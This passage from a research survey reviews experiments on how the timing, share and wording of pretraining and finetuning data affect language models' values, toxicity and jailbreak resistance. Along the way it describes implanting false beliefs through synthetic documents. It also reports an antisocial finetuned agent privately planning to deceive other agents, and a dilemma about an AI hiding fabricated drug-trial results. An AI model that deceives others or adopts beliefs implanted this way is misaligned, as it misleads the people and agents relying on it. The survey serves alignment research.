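
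The second test used dilemmas that the training data did not target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. The early model chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the untreated model and 19 points less often than the late model, so adding the reflections late did not reduce risky choices.

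The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late and untreated models ranked learning and creativity highest. But the untreated model was the least misaligned on dilemmas about accepting human correction, which is one of the dispositions that safety researchers care about most.

The results were different for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. All the models with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the controls did, and the late model did as well as the early one or slightly better. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals learned in post-training.

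In an earlier write-up of their small-model results, Minder and colleagues reported that early reflections did better on jailbreaks too. A reader pointed out that the difference was within the margin of error and came mainly from one test, and the researchers largely agreed. The full experiments support the reader's criticism.

### Dependence on post-training

The early reflections made little visible difference before post-training. The early base model scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the untreated one scored 49.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the two models were 2.8 points apart before post-training and 18.2 points apart after it. Tice and colleagues instead found a large gap between their base models, which post-training narrowed.

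The early model's advantage on dilemmas appeared only with the rewritten conversations, and not when Minder and colleagues used the same questions with their original answers. They call the missing step persona binding, meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant with the character who wrote the reflections. Matching the marker that introduces the assistant had only a small effect, so the connection seems to depend on what the answers are like.

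A further experiment tested whether anything transfers directly from the reflections to the assistant. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article, then asked the models questions that called for it. The early model still cited the article at 21% of its usual rate, while the untreated model never did. This is good evidence of transfer, though citing an article is easier than acting on it.

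The advantage in values was fairly durable once post-training had brought it out. It remained when the share of safety conversations in the post-training data ranged from 0% to 60%. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of every model, but the models given the data early kept their advantage. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in all of the models, and mixing in 3,000 safety conversations restored it.

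### A larger advantage at a larger scale

Minder and colleagues ran the comparison at two scales, 1.7 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters with 500 billion tokens. At the larger scale, the early model's lead over the late one grew from about 4 points to 19 on the dilemmas and from about 7 points to 14 on the hardest constitution questions. The difference stayed roughly the same on the full constitution test and on jailbreaks.

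The larger model may have gained more because it was larger, or because it trained for longer or on more reflections. Its token budget was five times as large, and the number of reflections rose from about 10 million to 51 million. The two models also have different architectures. Two scales are not enough to separate these explanations, which have different implications for how much text a developer would need.

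The 4-point lead at the smaller scale may also be noise. All five small models chose the risky action between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time, and the researchers describe the effect as absent at that scale. The larger lead is harder to dismiss, especially because the model with reflections at both times shows it too. But that model was built from the early one, so it isn't an independent replication, and the reported error margins account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

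### Starting safety data partway through

A third experiment varied the starting point more finely. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and example conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. For some models, they also scattered a warning tag through harmful text. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, they trained each model only on safe text.

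With ordinary text generation, the models that started receiving safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were generally the safest, both as base models and after post-training. The model that never received the data was the least safe base model. After further finetuning on grade-school mathematics, which can weaken refusals, starting at 20% worked best.

Starting the safety data at the beginning of training worked best with a different generation method, SafeBeam, which develops several continuations at once and discards those the model predicts will probably lead to the warning tag. SafeBeam depends on how well the model has learned to associate the tag with harmful content, and the earliest start gives the model the most training on that association. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity also separated safe from harmful text best when the safety data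 had started early.

But when attackers optimized a string of characters to break each model, SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60%. With ordinary generation, the starting point made no noticeable difference against these attacks. The best starting point depended on both the attack and how the model generated its answers.

Models that started on safety data later also received less of it. If the data was added at a constant rate, the model that started 60% of the way through training received only 40% as much as the one that started at the beginning. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. That rules out safety simply increasing with the amount of data, but safety could still peak at a middle amount, which would produce the same results as a peak at a middle starting time. Delaying the safety data also delayed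 the model's first exposure to harmful subjects, which could have its own effect.

### Why the results differ

The type of test explains part of the disagreement. Neither Minder and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues found that models generally need the data from the first token to learn to refuse harmful requests. The large advantage of giving the data early appeared in tests of values, which used dilemmas and the harder questions about the constitution.

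This does not explain Tice and colleagues' results, because their questions resemble the dilemmas. In both, an AI must choose between two actions. Yet early reflections beat late ones by 19 points on the dilemmas, while on Tice and colleagues' questions, giving documents throughout training beat giving them in the final step by only 2. Model size does not explain the difference either. If the early advantage simply grew with size, it should have been larger in Tice and colleagues' models, which were bigger, at 6.9 billion parameters.

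The type of text may matter more. A model might need only a few hundred steps to absorb scenario documents that closely resemble the test. Learning from reflections, which comment on whatever web page they interrupt, could plausibly take longer because the model has to infer a character from millions of brief judgments and then apply that character's values to new situations. Minder and colleagues found that the speaker matters too, as third-person reflections did little to improve constitution following in their small models. No experiment has yet compared scenario documents and reflections at the same points in training.

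Post-training is probably another part of the answer. Tice and colleagues used ordinary conversations that were not specifically related to their documents. Under similar conditions, Minder and colleagues did not see their early advantage on dilemmas either. If Tice and colleagues had written post-training answers in the spirit of their aligned documents, the model trained on those documents throughout might have had a larger lead over the final-step model.

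In all three experiments, some of the benefit of early text appeared only when a later step made use of it. That step was matched post-training for Minder and colleagues and SafeBeam for Sam and colleagues. In Tice and colleagues' models, the benefit of the 5 billion early tokens appeared only after post-training. Testing only the base model could therefore make a late dose look better than it is.

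Specialist skills show a similar pattern. A model trained on a few hundred million tokens of chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs throughout pretraining, and again in finetuning, predicts new text of that kind better than a model trained on them only in finetuning. With a much smaller collection, introducing the data later can work better, because a long pretraining run repeats the same texts too often. These results are about predicting specialized text, so they only indirectly support claims about values.

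None of the three experiments gave a model the text early and then stopped. The "early" models in the experiments by Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, as did every model that Sam and colleagues gave safety data. The comparisons show what starting early adds to later exposure, but they cannot show whether the effect of early exposure alone would last through hundreds of billions of tokens of other text.

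## Varying the share of toxic and biased text in pretraining

People wrote most of the undesirable text in training corpora, and developers collect it along with other web text. Toxic text here means rude or hateful language of the kind that drives people out of a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2 were toxic, meaning that an automatic classifier scored them at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers usually try to filter such text out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" material from the pretraining data and then doing separate safety training.

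Base models exposed to less bad text generally behave better, which is the rationale for filtering. But for models that have been through post-training, several experiments suggest that removing all the bad text from pretraining can make them behave worse.

### Early experiments on base models

Controlled tests of filtering go back at least to 2021, when *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* tested removing toxic documents throughout training, with three cut-offs. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also compared models pretrained on corpora filtered at different toxicity thresholds. Heavier filtering in that study produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it and at answering unrelated questions.

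Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, looked for a way to keep toxic text in the training data without teaching the model to imitate it. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In their best method, they scored each sentence with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. Text the trained model wrote after a "good" label had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels. Dropping the worst documents also reduced toxicity considerably. Adding labels only in the last half or last tenth of training worked less well than using them throughout.

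Changing the pretraining text can also change a model's gender bias. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models, restarted pretraining from a point shortly before the end, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The data and its order were otherwise identical. The altered text made up the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of training, and one model also had a run with 63 billion. Stereotyped answers became less common at all four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On a test of which pronoun goes with which occupation, the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites.

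*Pythia* suggests that larger models respond more because they learn such associations better. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found the reverse when they swapped pronouns early in the training of two OLMo 2 models. Bias fell in both, but more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. However, the smaller model was more biased to begin with, and it trained on altered text for 500 gradient steps, compared with 150 for the larger one. I wouldn't draw a conclusion about size from either experiment.

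The content of the altered text does seem to matter. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, worked with very small models and a corpus of about 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which made the corpus 59% larger and clearly reduced bias. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates reduced bias only slightly.

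### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the share of toxic text and then put each model through post-training, which none of the experiments above did. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of clean text constant and trained each configuration with two seeds.

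They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was to prompt the models for respectful output. They also finetuned models on example conversations, and on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimization. Finally, they used steering, which doesn't change the model's parameters. They found directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushed the activity away from them while the model was writing.

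The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the models pretrained on 0% and 10% toxic data. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations.

| Treatment | Toxigen, 0% | Toxigen, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
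| Example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The untreated model was more toxic with 4chan in its training data. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the model trained on clean data alone. The benefit was small for example conversations and large for preference pairs and steering.

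Adding more toxic data reduced the models' toxicity only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a share of 10% and rose beyond that. With both kinds of finetuning, toxicity was lowest at 15% on Toxigen and 10% on Real Toxicity Prompts. At 20%, the finetuned models were still less toxic than the ones pretrained without 4chan.

The last row of the table somewhat overstates the benefit of toxic data, because strong steering damaged the 10% model's general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's. It is fairer to compare weak steering of the 10% model with strong steering of the clean one. On Toxigen, the 10% model still scores better, at 16.3 against 19.8, with much less damage. On Real Toxicity Prompts, weak steering of the 10% model roughly matches medium steering of the clean one, again with less damage.

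The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Without steering, attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

### Why toxicity might become easier to remove

Li and colleagues base their explanation on superposition. A model has to represent far more features, such as topics or tones of voice, than it has independent dimensions of internal activity, so the directions for different features overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap heavily with those of common, harmless features, in which case suppressing it will disturb them too.

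They measure this overlap as entanglement. If *v_i* is the direction for feature *i*, scaled to length one, its entanglement is the largest value of |*v_i* · *v_j*| for any other feature *j*. Entanglement is 0 when the feature's direction is orthogonal to all the others, and 1 when another feature has the same or exactly opposite direction.

To test the idea, they trained a toy model to represent 12 features in only four dimensions, and made some of the features rare. As they added data on the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell sharply towards the average for the others, about 0.8, meaning that their directions became more separate.

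The evidence from the language models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the one trained on clean data. The 25% model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters more for steering because steering adjusts only 30 heads.

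This fits the explanation but does not establish it. The researchers compared only the two ends of the range, so the classifier results don't explain why the benefit peaked at around 10%. It's also less obvious why a more separate direction should help preference training, which changes the model's parameters instead of pushing along a chosen direction. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such training leaves the mechanism for toxic output in place and teaches the model to bypass it. That may be easier for a model that recognizes toxicity well.

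### How the two curves can slope in opposite directions

The toxicity of a finished model is the toxicity of its base model minus the amount that post-training removes. Adding toxic text to the pretraining data raises both the base model's toxicity and the amount removed, so the finished model becomes less toxic whenever the amount removed grows faster.

On Toxigen, raising the share of toxic data from 0% to 10% increased the base model's score by 8.1 points. Preference training lowered the clean model's score by 2.5 points and the 10% model's by 22.0, a difference of 19.5, so the 10% model finished 11.4 points below the clean one. Training on example conversations lowered the scores by 2.1 and 11.9 points. That difference of 9.8 was only slightly larger than the base model's increase, so the benefit was less than two points.

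This also explains how there can be a best share of toxic text. Once the model represents toxicity well enough, more toxic text presumably does little to help post-training but may keep making the base model worse. The best share therefore depends on the post-training method. With a weaker method, or none, it could be zero.

### Filtering compared with rewriting and labelling

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters to test whether a model could learn about harmful subjects without reading the original harmful text. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and used another language model to rewrite moderately harmful pages, adding context and explaining the danger. For example, it turned a page showing postcards of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

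The researchers turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational articles about why such requests are wrong. In the last version, they added the warning tags and the SafeBeam generation method that Sam and colleagues later reused.

The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after post-training and a further round of finetuning on grade-school mathematics.

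| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| With refusals added | 25.1 |
| With moral education added | 20.0 |
| With warning tags and SafeBeam added | about 8 |

Filtering alone made the model five points less safe than leaving the data unfiltered. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. This is the only comparison in the table that supports Li and colleagues' claim about raw toxic text, and the difference is modest. The later improvements came from adding text that explains harm or demonstrates good behaviour, rather than raw toxic text.

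The final step also changes how the model generates its answers, so its effect cannot be attributed entirely to the data. But including the tags in pretraining did seem necessary. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, the success rate after the mathematics finetuning was about 30%.

Harmful requests almost never succeeded against any of the models tested immediately after safety post-training. The mathematics finetuning then nearly quadrupled the success rate for the model with standard pretraining but hardly changed it for the safety-pretrained model. A developer who tested the models only before this finetuning would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference.

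Sam and colleagues' safe-only base model did poorly, which suggests the same conclusion, but I would not count this as an independent replication because the two teams overlap and used the same safety datasets. The models that did better were also trained on example refusals, so their advantage may have come from those rather than from exposure to harmful subjects.

### Where more bad text made the finished model worse

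Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same text-to-image model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. The model produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time when the share was 0%, 20.6% when it was 1.2%, 25.5% when it was 5% and 26.4% when it was 9.6%. The differences appeared only with prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of images were unsafe regardless of the share.

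Friedrich and colleagues also tested the share of unsafe images separately from their number. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images in a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. But every model trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller collection repeated each image about eight times as often. They therefore trained another model for twice as long at a fixed share of 0.6%, which doubled its exposure to unsafe images. Unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%, so the share seems to be what matters in this setting.

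These models had no safety training that could have used what they had learned about unsafe images, so their curve is best compared with that of Li and colleagues' base models. Clean pretraining gave little lasting protection. When the model pretrained without unsafe images was finetuned on a small, entirely safe set of photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 points.

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts and then on 5,000 general instruction examples. They varied the mix of "junk" posts, which were short and very popular, and control posts, which were long and had no likes or replies. The model's risk score for following harmful instructions was about 68 out of 100 with 0% or 20% junk and about 90 with 50% or more.

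Other traits did not follow this pattern. On a personality questionnaire, the model's psychopathy score was about 40 with 0% or 20% junk, 29 with 50%, and 74 or more with 80% or 100%. The original model had scored 2, so about half of the total rise occurred with no junk. The junk was short popular posts rather than toxic text, and the later training was not aimed at safety, but the result does show that ordinary instruction training cannot be relied on to turn bad text into an advantage.

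### Extending the result to larger models

Li and colleagues' models were trained on very little text by current standards. Their 10% share was about 2 billion tokens of 4chan. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, like the largest used for Olmo 3, 0.1% toxic text would be nearly 6 billion tokens. Even after heavy filtering, a corpus that large may contain enough toxic text for a model to represent toxicity well if the model needs a certain amount, but it could fall short if the model needs a certain share.

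Superposition is another reason the best share of toxic text may change with model size. Larger models have more dimensions, so they may be able to represent toxicity in a fairly separate direction without added toxic data. If so, the best share would shrink as models grow, perhaps to below what the web already contains.

A convincing test would pretrain models of several sizes with toxic shares from zero to well above the natural level, then give them all the same modern post-training, including reinforcement learning. The result would extend to larger models if, at each size, the model that was least toxic after post-training had some toxic text in its pretraining data. Adding clean text while keeping the number of toxic tokens fixed would show whether the number or the share matters. The experiment would need several training runs per condition. It would also need a second test after unrelated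 finetuning, since the differences Maini and colleagues found appeared only then.

Toxicity is also unusually easy to target because a classifier can often recognize it from a single sentence, whereas whether a statement is deceptive usually depends on what the speaker knows and wants. It remains unclear whether pretraining on more text about deceptive AI makes deception easier to train away, but Tice and colleagues' misalignment-upsampled model improved enough after post-training to make this worth testing.

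## Graded doses of synthetic documents in open models

Pretraining a new model for every dose is expensive, so most of the experiments on text about AI compared only one or two doses with none. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers write documents that resemble pretraining text and finetune an existing model on them. This costs far less, so they can train copies of the model on different amounts of text and repeat each run with several seeds. Kumar and colleagues ran the most explicit dose series of this kind, in a study of what models learn about the people who use AI.

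### Four accounts of why people use AI

The researchers drew their 1,625 scenarios from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use AI assistants. For each scenario they planned about eight documents, fixing the genre, length, outline and names, and had a language model write each document in four versions. The versions differ in the motive they present as most common among AI users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of one's own, or just finishing the task. In the antisocial version of a scenario about surveying a field's literature, researchers use AI to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders.

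Each corpus contains 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words, in 30 genres, including press releases and podcast transcripts. Every document either reports its claim as a finding or takes it for granted. Real writing about AI users is much more mixed, so a model trained only on one of these corpora receives an extreme dose.

Training Qwen3-32B, an open assistant model with 32 billion parameters, on that full dose of the antisocial corpus raised its agreement with the antisocial claims from 6.7% to 97.8%. The training also changed behaviour that the documents never describe. In the trust game, the model sent $0.08 of its $10 to a person with a record of ten unfair exchanges, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. It attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while none of the other models did so for more than 2%.

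In the fishery, the stock doubles each month up to a limit of 100 tons, so five agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. Five copies of the original model kept this up for twelve months in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one copy with an antisocial model, none of 15 groups lasted the year. The antisocial model caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and in every run its private notes for that month contained a plan to mislead the others. When the replacement was a prosocial model, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

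In a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, a single antisocial agent again caused all 15 groups to collapse, but the contrast was weaker because many other groups collapsed too. Only 7 of 15 groups lasted with a prosocial newcomer, and 3 of 5 lasted with no newcomer.

### From 14 documents to 12,358

For the dose series, Kumar and colleagues replaced varying proportions of a 14.1-million-token stream of ordinary web text with evenly spaced antisocial documents. They trained Qwen3-32B on each mixture for 1,299 gradient steps, about three passes through the stream.

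| Antisocial share of tokens | Different documents | Approximate tokens in them | Estimated readings, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14–15 | 14,000 | 42–45 |
| 1% | 130–131 | 140,000 | 392–395 |
| 10% | 1,286–1,305 | 1.4 million | 3,880–3,937 |
| 100% | 12,358 | 14 million | 38,871 |

About 130 documents, each used about three times in training, were therefore enough to raise agreement with the antisocial claims from 13.3% with web text alone to 64.4% at a dose of 1%. The next hundredfold increase in dose added 33 percentage points. Agreement generally rose with the dose, but the results at 10% varied more between seeds, and one of the three models at that dose gave usable answers to only 15 of 20 multiple-choice questions. The researchers do not claim to have found a minimum effective dose.

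These percentages are shares of a short finetuning run, not of a pretraining corpus. The 1% dose here was 130 documents, which would make up about 0.00003% of Tice and colleagues' pretraining corpus. Their own 1% dose was about 35,000 times as much text. Finetuning was also the last stage of training, so no later stage could weaken what the model had learned. A developer therefore cannot use the series to work out what share of a pretraining corpus would have the same effect.

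It also cannot separate the number of documents from their share, because in a stream of fixed length the two rise together. Kumar and colleagues did measure beliefs at up to eight points during training and plot them against the estimated number of antisocial documents the model had read by then, counting repeats:

*E*(*t*) = 32,768 × *t* × *D*/*T*

*t* is the number of gradient steps so far, 32,768 is the number of tokens per step, *D* is the number of different antisocial documents and *T* is the length of the stream in tokens. By this estimate, the 1% model finished training with about 390 readings, and the 10% model reached that number by step 130.

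Those two exposures still differ. The 1% model had been trained on 130 documents three times each, while the 10% model had been trained on about 390 documents once. At step 130 the learning rate was also less than halfway through its initial increase, so each pass over a document changed the model less. The researchers therefore do not infer a common threshold from the plot.

### Equal beliefs and unequal transfers

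Some of the antisocial documents describe how AI assistants behave when people misuse them. A model might learn to behave badly from those passages rather than from the claims about people. To test this, the researchers repeated the whole dose series with the version of the corpus that leaves out descriptions of how assistants behave.

| | Original corpus | Corpus without assistant behaviour |
|---|---|---|
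| Agreement at 1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Sent to an unfamiliar person at 1% | 4.38 dollars | 5.41 dollars |
| Agreement at 100% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Sent to an unfamiliar person at 100% | 3.51 dollars | 4.88 dollars |

Belief was almost the same for both corpora, but transfers differed between them by $1.03 at the low dose and $1.37 at the high dose. Increasing the dose a hundredfold had a smaller effect, lowering transfers by $0.87 with one corpus and $0.53 with the other.

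None of these gaps is large compared with the variation between seeds. On a later version of the same test, the full-dose models' average transfers had standard errors of about a dollar. The two corpora differed more clearly in a game where the other player cannot send anything back. The full-dose model trained on the first corpus gave a person $3.02 on average, while the one trained on the second gave $9.39.

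Both corpora may have taught the same view of users, and the passages about assistants may also have affected the model's view of its own role. But the filter missed a document in the second corpus that still describes an AI system as optimized for a world of manipulators. The researchers also generated that whole corpus from scratch instead of deleting sentences from the first.

Kumar and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on a similar amount of Tice and colleagues' text about misaligned AI, using the same recipe. Its agreement with the antisocial claims stayed at 7.8%. Another model graded answers to open-ended questions for alignment, from 0 to 100. The model trained on text about misaligned AI scored 85, about the same as the original model's 84. The model trained on text about exploitative people scored 23.

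About 14.5 million tokens describing bad AI did not change this score, while a similar number describing bad people lowered it by 60 points. After training on the text about AI, though, the model predicted that strangers would return less money, and only 5 of 15 fishery groups that included an agent using this model lasted the year. The model might also have done worse on Tice and colleagues' questions, which resemble those documents much more closely.

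Gloomy writing alone did not produce the antisocial results either. The researchers trained another model on stories of pure bad luck, such as a late frost that ruins an orchard. It sent somewhat less money than the original model, but it did not adopt the antisocial claims or become suspicious of users. They ran this control with only one seed.

### The same dose for different claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, needed much more text to implant false facts. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is at least seven times as much text as the 1% dose that shifted beliefs about AI users.

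The claim's prior plausibility to the model probably explains much of the gap. The 24 false facts ranged from believable news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. With 10,000 documents, the model mostly accepted the more plausible ones when asked directly, while adding more documents still increased acceptance of the most absurd ones. The probability the model gave the false answer in a multiple-choice test before training on the documents predicted success fairly well, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most measures. Pretraining data contains many recipes that bake cakes at 350°F, so documents recommending 450°F contradict a lot of what the model was trained on. It presumably contains much less about what motivates AI users.

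Other differences would also have helped the documents about users. They were about twice as long, and the model read each one three times.

Slocum and colleagues found that, for the more plausible facts, they could use far fewer documents and repeat them without weakening belief, if they kept the number of training steps constant. This did not work for the facts that were hardest to instill. For one of them, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50% with the same amount of training.

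The benefit of variety also depended on the test. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. This hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it made a large difference when the model had to apply the fact indirectly, for example by estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Researchers who only test whether a model agrees with a claim could conclude that repetitive text is good enough.

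The amount of training needed also depends on how researchers update the model. Slocum and colleagues, like Kumar and colleagues, used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With the smallest possible set, one pass through the 40,000 documents was much less effective, but ten passes restored most of the effect. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and caution that values may behave differently.

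### Stating a claim and describing a scene

Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise poor synthetic documents, which contradicted the intended fact in places, supported it vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Each revision had a different aim. Making the documents consistent with the fact, or making them state it more directly, greatly increased the model's belief in it, while making them more realistic helped much less.

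The models believed the documents' claims about as strongly whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests. Even marking the documents as false reduced belief only in the most absurd claims.

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested the effect of wording on a question of values. They wrote pairs of short passages about animals, with the two passages in each pair differing in one feature, such as whether they used moral vocabulary. For example, one passage says there is a moral duty to free an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, and its partner says there is a protocol for doing so. For each feature, they trained one copy of a model on 100 passages that had it and another copy on the 100 partners. The passages average about 140 characters, so each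 copy was trained on only around 3,000 tokens.

The models' response was measured on 50 questions about animal welfare, each with two prepared answers that used nearly the same vocabulary. The first answer favoured the animals, and the second acknowledged the concern but prioritised something else. The score is the average log-probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. The table shows how much each feature changed the score, averaged over five seeds.

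| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Evaluative language | +0.164 | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

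An effect of +0.192 means that the ratio of the two per-token probabilities rose by about a fifth. All nine effects were statistically significant in the Llama model, and six were significant in the Mistral model. A tenth feature, first-person perspective, had no significant effect in either model.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model adopts a position its training text asserts, but learns only the scene from text that describes one. That fits the finding about false facts, but style could also explain part of their result. They acknowledge that the pro-animal answers in their test used slightly more declarative sentences, while the other answers made more concessions, so training on assertive text could favour the pro-animal answers for their style. This is plausible because the certainty passages assert nothing about ethics; one, for example, states only that sensors have confirmed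 the presence of an animal.

Certainty and hedging are also nearly opposites, so their effects should be similar in size. They were in the Llama model, but in the Mistral model hedging had a clear effect and certainty had almost none.

Most of the trained Llama models ended up less favourable to animals than the original, which already preferred the pro-animal answer to 48 of the 50 questions. The original scored 0.774, compared with 0.656 for the model trained on emotional passages and 0.485 for the one trained on the unemotional passages paired with them. Emotional language had a positive effect only in the sense that it lowered the score less than unemotional language did. Among the features with positive effects, only moral vocabulary, evaluative language and severe harm raised the score above the original model's.

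The smaller effects in the Mistral model may mean that larger models need more text. Brazilek and Dunn think 100 passages may be close to the minimum for a model of that size. But the two models come from different families, and Slocum and colleagues found that among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in false facts was as strong or stronger in the larger ones. They used 40,000 documents, which may have been more than enough for every size.

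### Documents and question-and-answer pairs

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared teaching a value through documents with teaching it through example conversations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on roughly 2,500 examples of one kind or the other. The documents, many written as institutional reports, associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The conversations were question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant answered questions about animals compassionately.

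Another language model judged the models' answers to 26 open-ended questions. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%. But the documents were much longer, and the second model learned only from the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. It trained on 0.19 million relevant tokens, compared with 5.12 million for the other. This 27-fold difference could account for the gap in scores even if the format had no effect.

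The experiments with false facts suggest that it accounts for a good part. Slocum and colleagues also tried training on conversations instead of documents. Training only on the assistant's side produced weaker belief, but training on both sides worked as well as documents did. Form still made some difference, since plain explanatory text worked less well than documents with a fictional setting, even with the same number of tokens. Anthropic has also compared documents with chat data in its own models.

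The documents' advantage did not last through ordinary instruction training. After 2,500 unrelated examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%. The effect of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents survived much longer post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training matters, since they added documents to a finished assistant and Tice and colleagues added them to base models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used a dose about a thousand times smaller.

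Two further comparisons changed the documents' content but not their format. In one, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained base models on 5,400 documents that either said AI assistants naturally develop compassion for animals or praised concern for animal welfare without mentioning AI. The first version made the models noticeably more compassionate, as the persona selection view would predict.

In the other comparison, three language models wrote documents from the same template. Training on text by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only one model per generator. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the answers, so it may have favoured models that had picked up its writing style.

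### Traces of narrow training

Finetuning a model on a single subject changes it in ways that scattering the same documents through a pretraining corpus probably would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 finetuned models with that of their originals on random web text, averaging the difference over the first few tokens of 10,000 texts. This average difference revealed the subject of the finetuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

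Amplifying this difference made the models write text like their training data. One model that had learned false facts about baking produced something that looked like a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent that could examine the differences and ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but couldn't examine the differences identified it for 39%.

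The researchers suspect overfitting. If every document is about baking, a model can predict them better by always leaning towards baking. When the researchers removed this constant bias from three models, all three got worse at predicting the finetuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

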